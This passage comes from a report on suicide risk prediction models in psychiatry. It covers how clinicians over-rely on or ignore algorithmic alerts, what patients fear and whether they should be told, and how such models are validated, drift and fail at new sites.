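When predictions came without explanations, a biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. An overall improvement could therefore hide serious harm to a small group. If a model were sound for 90% of patients and biased for the other 10%, these figures imply that clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, while their accuracy for the small group would fall by 11. A psychiatric model trained on uneven records might have this effect, because it would repeatedly make errors about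 the same kinds of patients.

Both experiments are several years old, and neither tested a suicide score, which is harder than a diagnosis to check for a single patient.

### Newer experiments and other specialties

A more recent but very small experiment is closer to mental health care. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read four real children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software suggested a conclusion and underlined sentences that matched diagnostic criteria.

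When the suggestion was right, the trainees made 11 of 16 decisions correctly and the fully trained clinicians made 9 of 16 correctly. When it was wrong, the trainees made none of 4 correctly and the trained clinicians made 4 of 6 correctly. Confidence was about the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees are especially prone to overreliance. That may be true, but the only evidence is the ten decisions made after wrong suggestions, which concerned just two children, whose cases may have been harder than the rest.

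In one child's record, the researchers had also forgotten to delete a sentence stating that he had autism. Four of the six participants who saw the software's wrong suggestion still made the wrong decision about him. So did three of the six who saw no suggestion, so clinicians can evidently miss decisive information in a long record even without a wrong suggestion from software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews stronger evidence from other specialties. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but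 not how often this would happen in practice.

In another study, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% without AI and 39% with it on cases where the AI had missed a cancer. The AI's failure to flag these cancers seems to have made the readers more likely to miss cancers they could have found alone, which is an error of omission.

Language models cause similar problems. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians, those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. But physicians can also fail to benefit from good suggestions. In an earlier trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

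These failures may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital that replaced a model with advice from senior colleagues might still have the problem, although a colleague is easier to question.

### How far could clinicians trust the Vanderbilt model?

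Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has tested a suicide risk model both with its scores hidden from clinicians and with them shown. Walsh and colleagues first ran it with the scores hidden, from June 2019 to April 2020, on visits by 77,973 patients to the hospital's wards, emergency department and surgical service. In the highest-risk group, staff would have needed to screen 271 patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide within 30 days, and 23 to find one with recorded suicidal thoughts. Across all visits, about 1 in 900 preceded a recorded attempt, so the rate in the highest-risk group was roughly three times the average.

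Walsh and colleagues consider it feasible to screen 271 patients to find one future suicide attempt, and they compare this number with 418 for cholesterol screening when doctors introduced it. The comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the cholesterol figure refers to preventing a death from heart disease, whereas staff might not be able to prevent a suicide attempt that the model predicts.

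The score was also more reliable in some settings than in others. Its AUC for attempts was 0.80 across the medical centre but only 0.54 in the psychiatric service, hardly better than chance. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared the Vanderbilt model with the screening that clinicians already used in that population. Clinicians would have had to evaluate 172 patients flagged by the model, with its threshold set to catch 35% of attempts, to find one who would attempt suicide within 90 days. With the existing screening, they would have had to evaluate 39, so clinicians in that setting would have been right to trust the screening over the score.

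A low score did not rule out a suicide attempt either. In the parts of the medical centre that did not routinely screen everyone for suicide risk, the silent test recorded 58 attempts, and 29 of them followed visits that scored below 2%. The hospital later set its alert threshold at 2% in similar settings, so half of these attempts would have occurred without a prior alert.

### What did clinicians do with the alerts?

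The hospital then ran a randomised trial in three groups of neurology clinics, where some patients have an increased risk of suicide but not every clinic screens for it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report that 596 of 7,732 visits over six months scored at least 2%. For a random half of these, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician. For the rest, the patient's file showed only an icon and the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over the icon.

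| | Pop-up alert | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better, but only about half of the clinicians' decisions to assess led to an assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have clicked the button to close the window. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's announcement says that the pop-ups led doctors to conduct assessments for 42% of alerts, but that is how often clinicians decided to assess, and they documented an assessment for only 22% of alerts.

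A year earlier, when there were no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The rate was almost three times as high with the pop-up and about half as high with the icon. The researchers did not randomise this comparison, so it can't show that the icon discouraged clinicians from assessing patients.

Little is known about why clinicians ignored the alerts. They left comments at only 40 of the 596 visits. In 32 of those comments, they noted whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. In four, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient, and in two, they wrote that they had put off the screening. Clinicians who dismissed an alert without comment may have had different reasons.

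The trial did not test whether alerts prevent suicide. It was too small, and every flagged patient's clinician received some form of alert. Neither group had a recorded suicide attempt or recorded suicidal thoughts within 30 days. At the rates from the silent test, about two attempts and 26 records of suicidal thoughts would have followed 596 high-scoring visits. Chance could easily explain the lack of attempts, but not the lack of recorded suicidal thoughts. Either the model worked less well in neurology clinics than elsewhere, or staff there seldom recorded such thoughts.

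The model estimated the flagged patients' average risk of an attempt at about 3.4%, which would have meant about 20 attempts. The records show no attempts missed by the clinicians who ignored the alerts, although an attempt treated at another hospital might not appear in them.

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a larger, planned test that adds a suicide risk model to psychiatric care in three health systems. In this design, clinics switch from usual care to the new system in a random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those that have not. In usual care there, clinicians may stop asking about suicide when a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and a score could give them a reason to continue.

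### Why clinicians defer

Time pressure makes it harder to question a score, because checking it means reading the record and talking to the patient, while following it may take one click. Hildt reports concern that clinicians with heavy workloads will rely too much on opaque systems and may see a model trained on a huge database as an authority they ought to follow.

Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to defer to a score. If a psychiatrist discharges a flagged patient who then dies, the file shows that she overruled a warning, but nobody will know if she keeps a patient in hospital unnecessarily. In *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), a study of focus groups at Massachusetts General Hospital, clinicians raised liability more often than any other barrier, and some feared blame for not admitting a flagged patient. A psychiatrist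 can therefore defer to a score she doesn't believe, and better explanations or statistics wouldn't prevent this.

Clinicians may also reasonably assume that their hospital has tested any model it installs, but this is not always true. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time has little chance of noticing these error rates.

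### Why clinicians stop responding

Clinicians learn to ignore a system that gives false alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

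Suicide alerts are especially hard to learn from. At the rate in Vanderbilt's silent test, a clinician who received one high-risk flag every working day would wait more than a year, on average, for a flag that preceded an attempt, and might never hear about the attempt. The same clinician would meet a patient with recorded suicidal thoughts about once a month. An alert that prompts the clinician to check for suicidal thoughts therefore gives far more feedback than one that predicts an attempt, and the clinician may find it easier to keep taking seriously.

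A hospital can reduce alerts by raising the threshold, but then it misses more patients in danger. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (2025), a systematic review, found no study that examined the burden of alerts or considered clinicians' workload when choosing a threshold. It suggests reporting how well a model performs at a fixed alert rate, such as one patient in 20. This would at least show a clinic what it could achieve with its current staff.

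Whether clinicians ignore a score also depends on whose job it is to respond. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes alternatives to pop-ups and passive displays, including lists of high-risk patients and messages to a particular team. The veterans' programme uses such a list and assigns a clinician to each newly flagged patient. By 2021, almost every flag led to a review of care. The Vanderbilt icon gave neurologists an extra task during an appointment about something else. The settings are very different, but the contrast suggests that distrust of algorithms is not the only reason for low response rates.

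Some clinicians avoid asking about suicidal thoughts because they could not deal with the answer. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing Suicide Risk Screening* (2026), a study of children's primary care, identifies a lack of time and a lack of staff who could write a safety plan if a child disclosed such thoughts. More alerts would not solve these problems. Other clinicians ignore scores on principle. Nurses in the Dutch ward pilot did so because they thought acting on the scores would be punitive.

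### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians who come to depend on a system may do worse when it is unavailable. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

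van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration of skill loss and suggests that psychologists could lose diagnostic skills in a similar way. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. The step from spotting growths on a screen to interviewing a distressed person is also a large one.

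In psychiatry, the skill most at risk may be asking about suicide, which takes practice and some courage. If clinicians ask only after an alert, they will ask less often and perhaps less well. A health system could check for this by comparing how often clinicians ask unflagged patients about suicide before and after it introduces a score. A fall would be a warning sign of both lost skill and errors of omission.

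### What might help?

One proposal is that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the score. Early advice can influence which facts a person notices, so someone who has already formed a view may spot a bad recommendation more easily. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports this effect in a randomised experiment, but the participants were trainee teachers responding to classroom scenarios.

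Estimating risk before seeing the score suits a psychiatrist who is already assessing a patient. She could write down her estimate, look at the score and recheck the record if the two differ widely. The hospital could then learn whether clinicians' estimates improve after they see the score. But this approach can't work for an alert like Vanderbilt's, which is meant to prompt a neurologist to consider a patient's suicide risk.

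Another proposal is to show clinicians how uncertain the advice is. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that such cues help people match their trust to a system's reliability, and they plan to add them to their autism software. A suicide score has two kinds of uncertainty. The first is that a risk of 5% means 19 of 20 similar patients will not attempt suicide, and an alert could display the risk in those words. The second is that the 5% may be unreliable, for instance because the patient's record is nearly empty or the model was trained on few similar patients. Clinicians need to know this too, because a low score based on a nearly empty record is little reason for reassurance.

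Training may not be enough to stop clinicians from relying too much on AI. All 44 physicians in the language-model trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong advice still misled them. The course may have reduced its effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Training on the particular model might be more useful than a general course. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022), an interview study, recommends teaching clinicians why a model may or may not flag certain patients. For example, a nurse who knows that a suicide score leaves out recent bereavements and self-harm that nobody coded has a concrete reason not to assume that an unflagged patient is safe.

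Other remedies are meant to stop clinicians from ignoring flags. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) is the protocol for a primary care trial that uses a passive flag for patients at high risk of an opioid overdose. Some clinicians will also get prompts that require an active choice or ask them to justify their decision. The prompts might overcome the neglect seen with Vanderbilt's icon, but they could also encourage clinicians to defer to the flag, because following it is easier if only ignoring it requires a reason. In psychiatry, a hospital could avoid this by also requiring clinicians to give a reason other than the score whenever they restrict a flagged patient's freedom.

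## What can a score do to a patient, and should the patient be told?

Anna, Ben and Clare are invented outpatients in a health system that scores every patient's suicide risk once a month and contacts those above a threshold. Anna is above the threshold but was never going to attempt suicide. Ben is just below it and will attempt suicide in six weeks. Clare is above it and will attempt suicide unless something changes. The health system can't tell Anna from Clare by their scores, so it has to respond to both the same way.

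### Anna: a false alarm

Most flagged patients are in Anna's position, and the most likely harm to her is an unwanted conversation. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 62 patients in three American health systems, two of which were piloting Simon and colleagues' model for predicting suicide attempts. In one pilot, a flag prompted clinicians to assess patients at their next mental health appointment, and in the other, case managers phoned them. The subject surprised some of the 40 pilot patients, but none said the contact had made their mental health worse. However, the interviewers did not ask about this directly, most of the patients already knew the clinician or case manager, and more than half of those invited did not take part.

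Anna could also be labelled for years, because a note about a 90-day prediction may stay in her file long after the prediction expires. One interviewed patient, who had tried to get life insurance, feared that companies would use such information to refuse people. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 pregnant women and new mothers about a model that predicts postpartum depression. Some feared that a high score could lead to a visit from child protective services. Neither study reports a case in which a score had such consequences.

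A false alarm can still do Anna some good. She may be depressed without being suicidal, and an earlier appointment might help.

### Ben: a missed case

Researchers have documented many missed cases, but whether the model harms Ben depends on the care he would have received without it. If his clinicians still ask every patient about suicide, he is no worse off. He is worse off if the clinic reserves its few therapy places for flagged patients, or if a nurse is reassured by the absence of an alert. Experiments in breast screening have documented this kind of false reassurance, but in suicide prevention it is feared rather than documented.

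A threshold is also hard to justify to a patient who falls just below it. Benda and colleagues showed participants a mock-up in which software recommended a mental health referral above a 30% risk of postpartum depression. One patient asked what would happen to the people in the middle. A patient at 29% has practically the same risk as one at 31%, but would not get the referral.

### Clare: a correct flag

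Clare might get help in time. The evaluations of the veterans' programme found fewer recorded suicide attempts among flagged patients, but no fall in deaths. Some patients whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed also valued the contact itself because it showed that somebody cared.

A correct flag could still leave Clare or Anna worse off if her clinician responds by admitting her to hospital against her will.

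### When a flag tips the decision to admit

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, estimated the effects of involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Physicians admit the patients who worry them most, so simply comparing admitted and released patients would be misleading. But chance largely determines which emergency physician evaluates a patient there, and some physicians admit more readily than others. The researchers used those differences between physicians to isolate the effect of admission.

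Among patients whom some physicians would admit and others would release, involuntary admission raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Admission also reduced employment and earnings and led more people to use homeless shelters, which may help explain the harm.

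No algorithm triggered these admissions, and the study covers one county. Its results don't justify releasing patients whom every physician would admit. But a suicide score would probably have the most influence in the disputed cases, where a physician is undecided and may fear blame. At these rates, admitting 1,000 such patients would lead to about 10 more deaths.

Nobody knows how often flags lead to involuntary admission. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh noted in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (2018) that the frequency and severity of harms from wrong predictions were not well known. Four years later, Yarborough and colleagues were still asking researchers to track psychiatric admissions after health systems introduce a model. The small fall in psychiatric admissions among flagged veterans is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how many admissions were involuntary.

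### What patients accept and what they fear

The broadest study of patients' views is *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*, by Yarborough and Stumbo. They held four focus groups with 23 patients and relatives, surveyed 1,357 people, and interviewed patients, clinicians, administrators, model developers and a bioethicist. Respondents generally supported using their records to predict suicide risk, but they worried about privacy and wanted only clinicians they trusted to see the results. They also feared stigma, anxiety and strain on their relationship with their clinician.

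The framework groups these concerns under six headings, which a health system can turn into questions.

| Principle | Question for the health system |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can patients consent, and can they choose whether to reveal their risk? |
| Explainability | Do staff understand the model's limits and its more ambiguous predictors? |
| Beneficence and fair distribution | Can staff act on every flag at the chosen threshold? |
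| Privacy | Who can see the risk information, and could it stigmatise the patient? |
| Avoiding harm | What unexpected harms could follow? |
| Stewardship | Who will audit the model, monitor harms and handle complaints? |

Yarborough and Stumbo advise health systems to keep asking such questions after the model goes into use, and to set aside staff and money for audits and complaints.

In the later interviews, 42 of the 62 patients reacted positively to the models, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Fifty found it acceptable for a health system to contact people at risk. Thirteen volunteered that they feared such contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. A second group of 13, which shared only one member with the first, feared coercive treatment or legal consequences, and some of them had already experienced an involuntary admission or a police check at home. Patients strongly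 preferred to discuss their risk with a mental health professional trained to talk about suicide, ideally their own therapist.

*Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* (Dayal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found similar conditional support among nine young patients and one caregiver. The participants hoped a model would help people who were too afraid to ask for care, but they wanted explicit consent. One asked whether companies could buy the data. Another said that a doctor who spent a visit for a twisted ankle asking about depression would seem not to be listening.

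These interviews are more useful for identifying concerns than for measuring how common they are. They also provide little evidence of how people react to their own scores, because hardly any participants knew that a model had scored them.

### Must a health system tell patients?

A health system could tell patients that it scores their records, tell them their results, or both. The two pilot systems deliberately did neither. The veterans' programme expects clinicians to explain the flag, but at one facility only 7% of clinicians told the veteran about it.

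In *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk*, an essay for The Hastings Center, Faith Wershba uses an analogy to argue for openness with patients. A woman gives blood for a routine test, and her doctor also has it checked for a genetic risk of breast cancer without telling her. If the result is bad, she gets distressing news from a test she didn't know about, and she may stop trusting the doctor. A patient who first learns of a suicide screening when it flags her could feel the same.

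Many patients seem to care whether AI influences their treatment. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes work by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who cite surveys of American adults. In these surveys, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use.

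The main argument against a general duty to disclose is that doctors already use many aids, such as software that reads heart tracings, without telling patients. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues warn that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust. They would decide whether to disclose a tool based on the physical harm it could cause and how much the patient could do in response.

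By that standard, patients should know about a suicide score. A wrong flag could contribute to an involuntary admission, and a patient who knows about the flag can correct a false entry, explain what the record omits or decline extra contact. Benda and colleagues point out that American patients have a right to prompt access to their electronic records, so they may find a score online before anyone has explained it, even if clinicians meant to keep it from them.

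Telling patients about a bad model does not make it acceptable to use. In an editorial described by the Greenwall Foundation, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London argue that consent cannot replace evidence that a tool is safe, effective and fair. For example, consent would not have helped the Black patients whom the models in Coley's audit missed.

### May a patient refuse?

McKernan and colleagues argue that patients capable of making the decision should be able to opt out of AI monitoring, even if this makes the system more complicated. They also recommend renewing consent every year as the technology changes. They reason that a model can use highly sensitive notes and trigger an intervention the patient never sought.

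The people who refuse these predictions may be those who most need help. Doukas and colleagues warn that patients with severe depression or schizophrenia may opt out of new prediction methods altogether, which would widen the gap between their care and that of patients with milder illness.

If patients could refuse to be scored, the model would miss more of those at risk, and how many more would depend mainly on whether patients are scored by default. Suppose 500 of a health system's 100,000 patients will attempt suicide, and the model would flag 45% of those 500 if it scored everyone.

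| Rule | Share of the 500 whom the model scores | Attempts preceded by a flag |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | 100% | 225 |
| Opt-out, few refuse | 95% | 214 |
| Opt-out, many at risk refuse | 80% | 180 |
| Opt-in | 30% | 68 |

The shares are invented, but they show why an opt-out is the better compromise. It gives objectors a choice without excluding everyone who never fills in a form. But objectors can use it only if they know about it, and Wershba admits she doesn't fully understand the privacy forms she signs. A short, separate notice would be fairer than another clause in a long form. A health system could also let patients accept scoring but decline to hear the result.

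### Does scoring betray a confidence?

A patient may tell her therapist things she has told nobody else. Defenders of scoring argue that this information stays within medical care and that the health system uses it for her benefit. Many of the patients Yarborough and colleagues interviewed agreed, and saw no difference between using psychiatric history to predict suicide and using smoking history to predict cancer.

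A patient who confides in a clinician to get treatment may not expect a computer to use what she said to select her for a call from a stranger. If she starts holding back, her therapy suffers and the model loses information. One interviewed patient said that some people might already hide risk factors because they fear being hospitalized. A health system could check for this by seeing whether fewer patients report suicidal thoughts on questionnaires after it announces a model.

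Using records within the patient's own care team is defensible if she knows about it. It is much harder to defend if the score reaches an insurer, the police or child protective services, because she can no longer assume that the people who see it are trying to treat her. Wershba also raises a question about reusing patients' data to improve the model. If a hospital does this only for itself, it resembles ordinary quality improvement, but building a model for other health systems is closer to research, which patients might expect a right to refuse.

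### Can the news itself do harm?

One interviewed patient thought that learning she was at high risk might make her dwell on it and so increase the danger. Yarborough and colleagues call it a misconception that conversations about suicide cause suicidal thoughts, and cite a review which found that such conversations may reduce them. This is good evidence that clinicians can safely ask about suicide, but weaker evidence about the effect of telling a patient that a computer has classified her as high-risk.

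More direct evidence comes from a survey of 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward. They read three scripts that a clinician might use to explain a suicide-risk flag, then imagined hearing the one they preferred. 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards, and seven people agreed. This suggests that most patients could cope with the news, but a real call at a bad moment might feel very different. Even a small minority who felt hopeless would matter, because these patients have been flagged for suicide risk.

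The wording also matters. One script included a warning that in most cases the result did not apply to the person flagged. Another listed the risk factors in the veteran's record and included a question about what the veteran thought might help. Veterans said they understood the second script better, but Anna most needs the warning about false alarms. A clinician could combine the two by explaining what prompted the call, saying that most people with similar records do not attempt suicide, and asking how the patient is.

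Knowing about a risk can also help. Doukas and colleagues report that it can give patients a sense of control and encourage them to change what they can.

Disclosure is harder with teenagers, because telling the patient may also mean telling the parents. Clinicians in Dayal and colleagues' study expected that some young people would not want their families to know their risk. One participant wanted doctors to first find out how a family views mental illness, to avoid putting the patient in an unsafe situation.

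### When there is no effective care to offer

If a clinic has a treatment that prevents suicide attempts, ignoring Clare's flag means withholding help from her. The duty to act is less clear when nobody knows what works. A randomised trial in four American health systems, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), tested two outreach programmes on 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's summary, *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), reports that offering care management did not reduce self-harm compared with usual care, and that patients offered the skills training had a significantly higher risk of self-harm.

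Even a small risk of harm from outreach can outweigh its benefit, because so many flagged patients would not have attempted suicide anyway. Suppose a clinic flags 1,000 people, of whom 50 would attempt suicide, and its outreach programme prevents one in ten of those attempts, or five in total. If the programme provoked an attempt in 1% of the other 950 patients, it would cause nine or ten. It prevents more attempts than it causes only if that share stays below about 0.5%.

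Some clinicians in Dayal and colleagues' study therefore wanted good, accessible mental health care in place before anyone switched on the flags. One worried about becoming responsible for patients who weren't in the room and whom staff might not be able to reach. Without good care available, a flag may label the patient and leave the clinician with legal worries, while doing little to help either of them. Doukas and colleagues likewise argue that the stigma of a prediction depends partly on whether it leads to meaningful help.

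The counterargument is that waiting for a proven way to prevent suicide would leave treatable problems untreated. A conversation with Clare might reveal severe pain, insomnia or a drinking problem, and her clinician should offer to treat it even if nobody has shown that treatment will prevent a suicide attempt. This is a good reason to talk to flagged patients, but only as many as the clinic has time to see and treat. It does not justify admitting someone involuntarily just because a hospital bed is the only thing available.

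## How should a model be tested and corrected?

Clare's flag can help her only if the model works in her clinic and the care that follows works too. No single test can establish both, so a model needs a sequence of tests.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patients held out from training | Whether the model merely memorised its training cases | Whether it works later or elsewhere |
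| Later years at the same sites | Whether changes in coding, care or patients have made the scores wrong | Whether it works elsewhere |
| Other sites | Whether it depends on local patients and recording habits | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent running in live care | Whether the data arrive in time, and how many alerts staff would get | How staff would respond |
| Randomised trial of the model with its intervention | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit lasts |
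| Monitoring after launch | Whether accuracy, workload or fairness is getting worse | What would have happened without the model |

Few psychiatric models complete more than the first steps on this list. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that researchers had not tested most of these models on outside data, and that 94.5% of the models had a high risk of bias.

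### Keeping test patients out of the training data

Developers hold back some of their data for testing because a model can memorise the cases it learns from. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) specifies that nobody should appear in both the training and test data. Developers can easily break this rule with health records, which contain many visits by the same person.

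Suppose a woman has ten visits in the three months before a suicide attempt. If developers randomly assign 65% of all visits to the training data, six or seven of hers will usually end up there and the rest in the test data. A flexible model can learn her unusual combination of age, diagnoses and prescriptions and then match it to her visits in the test data. It will seem to have predicted her attempt, although the training data already included it.

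Josselyn and colleagues split their data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. XGBoost, the extreme gradient boosting method that the Dutch institution GGzE also used, reached an AUC of 0.98 on mental health visits. Of the visits it flagged, 99% preceded a suicide attempt, compared with only about 1 in 600 of all visits. Other suicide models perform far worse. The shared patients probably explain part of the result, because the AUC was only 0.81 when the researchers trained the same method on primary care visits and tested it on mental health visits.

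### Do the scores still work years later?

Health systems often take years to put a model into use, and their records change in the meantime. In *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (2021), Walker, Shortreed and colleagues took the formulas that Simon and colleagues had built on visits from 2009 to 2015 and applied them, unchanged, to visits from 2014 to 2017 in the same seven health systems. None of these visits had been part of the original study.

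By then, the systems had switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes. The share of mental health visits by people with a recent anxiety diagnosis had risen from 62% to 80%, and the share with a personality disorder diagnosis from 6% to 16%. Clinics were also asking far more patients about suicidal thoughts on the depression questionnaire.

| Outcome within 90 days | AUC, original test | AUC, 2014–2017 |
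|---|---|---|
| Attempt after a mental health visit | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Attempt after a general medical visit | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Death after a mental health visit | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Death after a general medical visit | 0.833 | 0.804 |

The models for attempts ranked visits as well as before, but the models for deaths did worse. Deaths are so rare that the original death models may have fitted chance patterns. Also, about a third of their predictors came from the questionnaire, and a recorded answer may mean something different once clinics give the questionnaire to many more patients.

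Walker and colleagues call the models well calibrated, which is fair for most visits but not for the highest scores, and staff would contact the patients with those scores first. Among the top 0.5% of mental health visits, the predicted risk of an attempt was 17.4% and the observed rate was 12.0%. For deaths after general medical visits, the predicted risk was 0.50% and the observed rate was 0.13%, so the model overstated the risk almost fourfold.

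The share of visits above a given threshold also changed. The score that had marked the top 5% of general medical visits in the original data now flagged about 7%. A clinic with 1,000 such visits a week would have had about 70 flags to handle instead of 50.

The re-test is good evidence that a suicide attempt model can still work after a few years and a change of coding system. But it used the same health systems and some of the same people, and its data are now nine years old.

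### Do they work in other places?

Josselyn and colleagues tested the published models for predicting suicide attempts at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, using 755,322 visits from 2017 to 2025. They also trained new models there and moved them between primary care and mental health care. They counted a visit as flagged if it scored above 0.5.

| Model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
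|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, primary care | Primary care | 0.67 | 25% | 3% |
| Published, mental health | Mental health | 0.65 | 3% | 1% |
| XGBoost, trained on primary care | Primary care | 0.80 | 22% | 47% |
| XGBoost, trained on mental health | Primary care | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| XGBoost, trained on mental health | Mental health | 0.98 | 70% | 99% |
| XGBoost, trained on primary care | Mental health | 0.81 | 2% | 10% |

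The published models did much worse in Josselyn and colleagues' test than in the seven systems that supplied their data. Josselyn and colleagues sensibly conclude that hospitals should test such models locally before adopting them. However, in their test the published primary care model gave roughly 1 visit in 100 a risk above 50%, while in Walker and colleagues' data even the top 0.5% of general medical visits had an average predicted risk of only 10.6%. A difference in how the two teams prepared the data might therefore explain some of the failure.

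The labels may differ too. The seven original systems also insure their patients, so they can use insurance claims to identify suicide attempts treated at other hospitals, which UMass may miss. Attempts followed 0.15% of visits at UMass, compared with 0.44% in the original data, and missing records could explain some of that gap.

An XGBoost model trained in mental health care ranked primary care visits almost as well as a model trained in primary care, but it caught no suicide attempts because its scores had shifted so low that almost none reached the 0.5 threshold. A random forest transferred the same way still caught 35% of attempts. A hospital that adopted a model like the XGBoost one with its original threshold would get almost no alerts and might wrongly find that reassuring. Choosing a new threshold on local data could fix much of this problem.

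The study's test data also included far too few attempts by Black patients for a subgroup audit, with one in primary care and twelve in mental health care. To measure a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 96 attempts. At the rate in the mental health test data, that would take about 49,000 visits by Black patients, eight times as many as the researchers had. Most health systems would have to pool their data with others.

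### The schizophrenia models that failed in new trials

The best-known failure of this kind comes from predicting treatment outcomes. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used 217 variables to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.50 for guessing.

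The models averaged 0.72 when tested on the patients whose data had trained them. The average fell to 0.60 in cross-validation within each trial. It fell to 0.54 when the researchers applied each model to the other four trials, and only 3 of the 20 pairings performed better than chance. Models trained on four trials and tested on the fifth did no better. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the trials had enrolled patients who were too different, had collected the wrong information, or had differed in ways no variable recorded.

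*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) offered a simpler explanation, that 217 variables were too many for so few patients. When many variables are useless, some will match the outcome by chance, and the model will rely on them. The researchers used 33 variables from 18 trials, then added meaningless simulated variables. The balanced accuracy of a random forest fell from 0.61 to 0.53, even though the training and test patients came from the same pool of trials. Without the meaningless variables, a combination of five methods reached 0.63, and 0.68 on three trials not used in training.

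Coutts and colleagues built remission models on two very different groups, Americans with long-standing schizophrenia and Europeans in a first episode of psychosis. Each model also predicted remission in the other group, with balanced accuracies of 63.5% and 65.7%, but performance varied by sex, ethnicity and medication.

The later studies show that outcomes in schizophrenia are somewhat predictable across trials, so the 2024 result does not rule out such models, but they remain weak. If 34 of 100 patients will reach remission, a model with 65% sensitivity and specificity correctly predicts remission for 22 of them and wrongly predicts it for 23 of the other 66.

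### Why an accurate model may not help patients

Accuracy is only one of the factors that determine how many suicide attempts a model prevents:

attempts prevented = attempts × sensitivity × share of flags that lead to extra care × share of attempts that the care prevents

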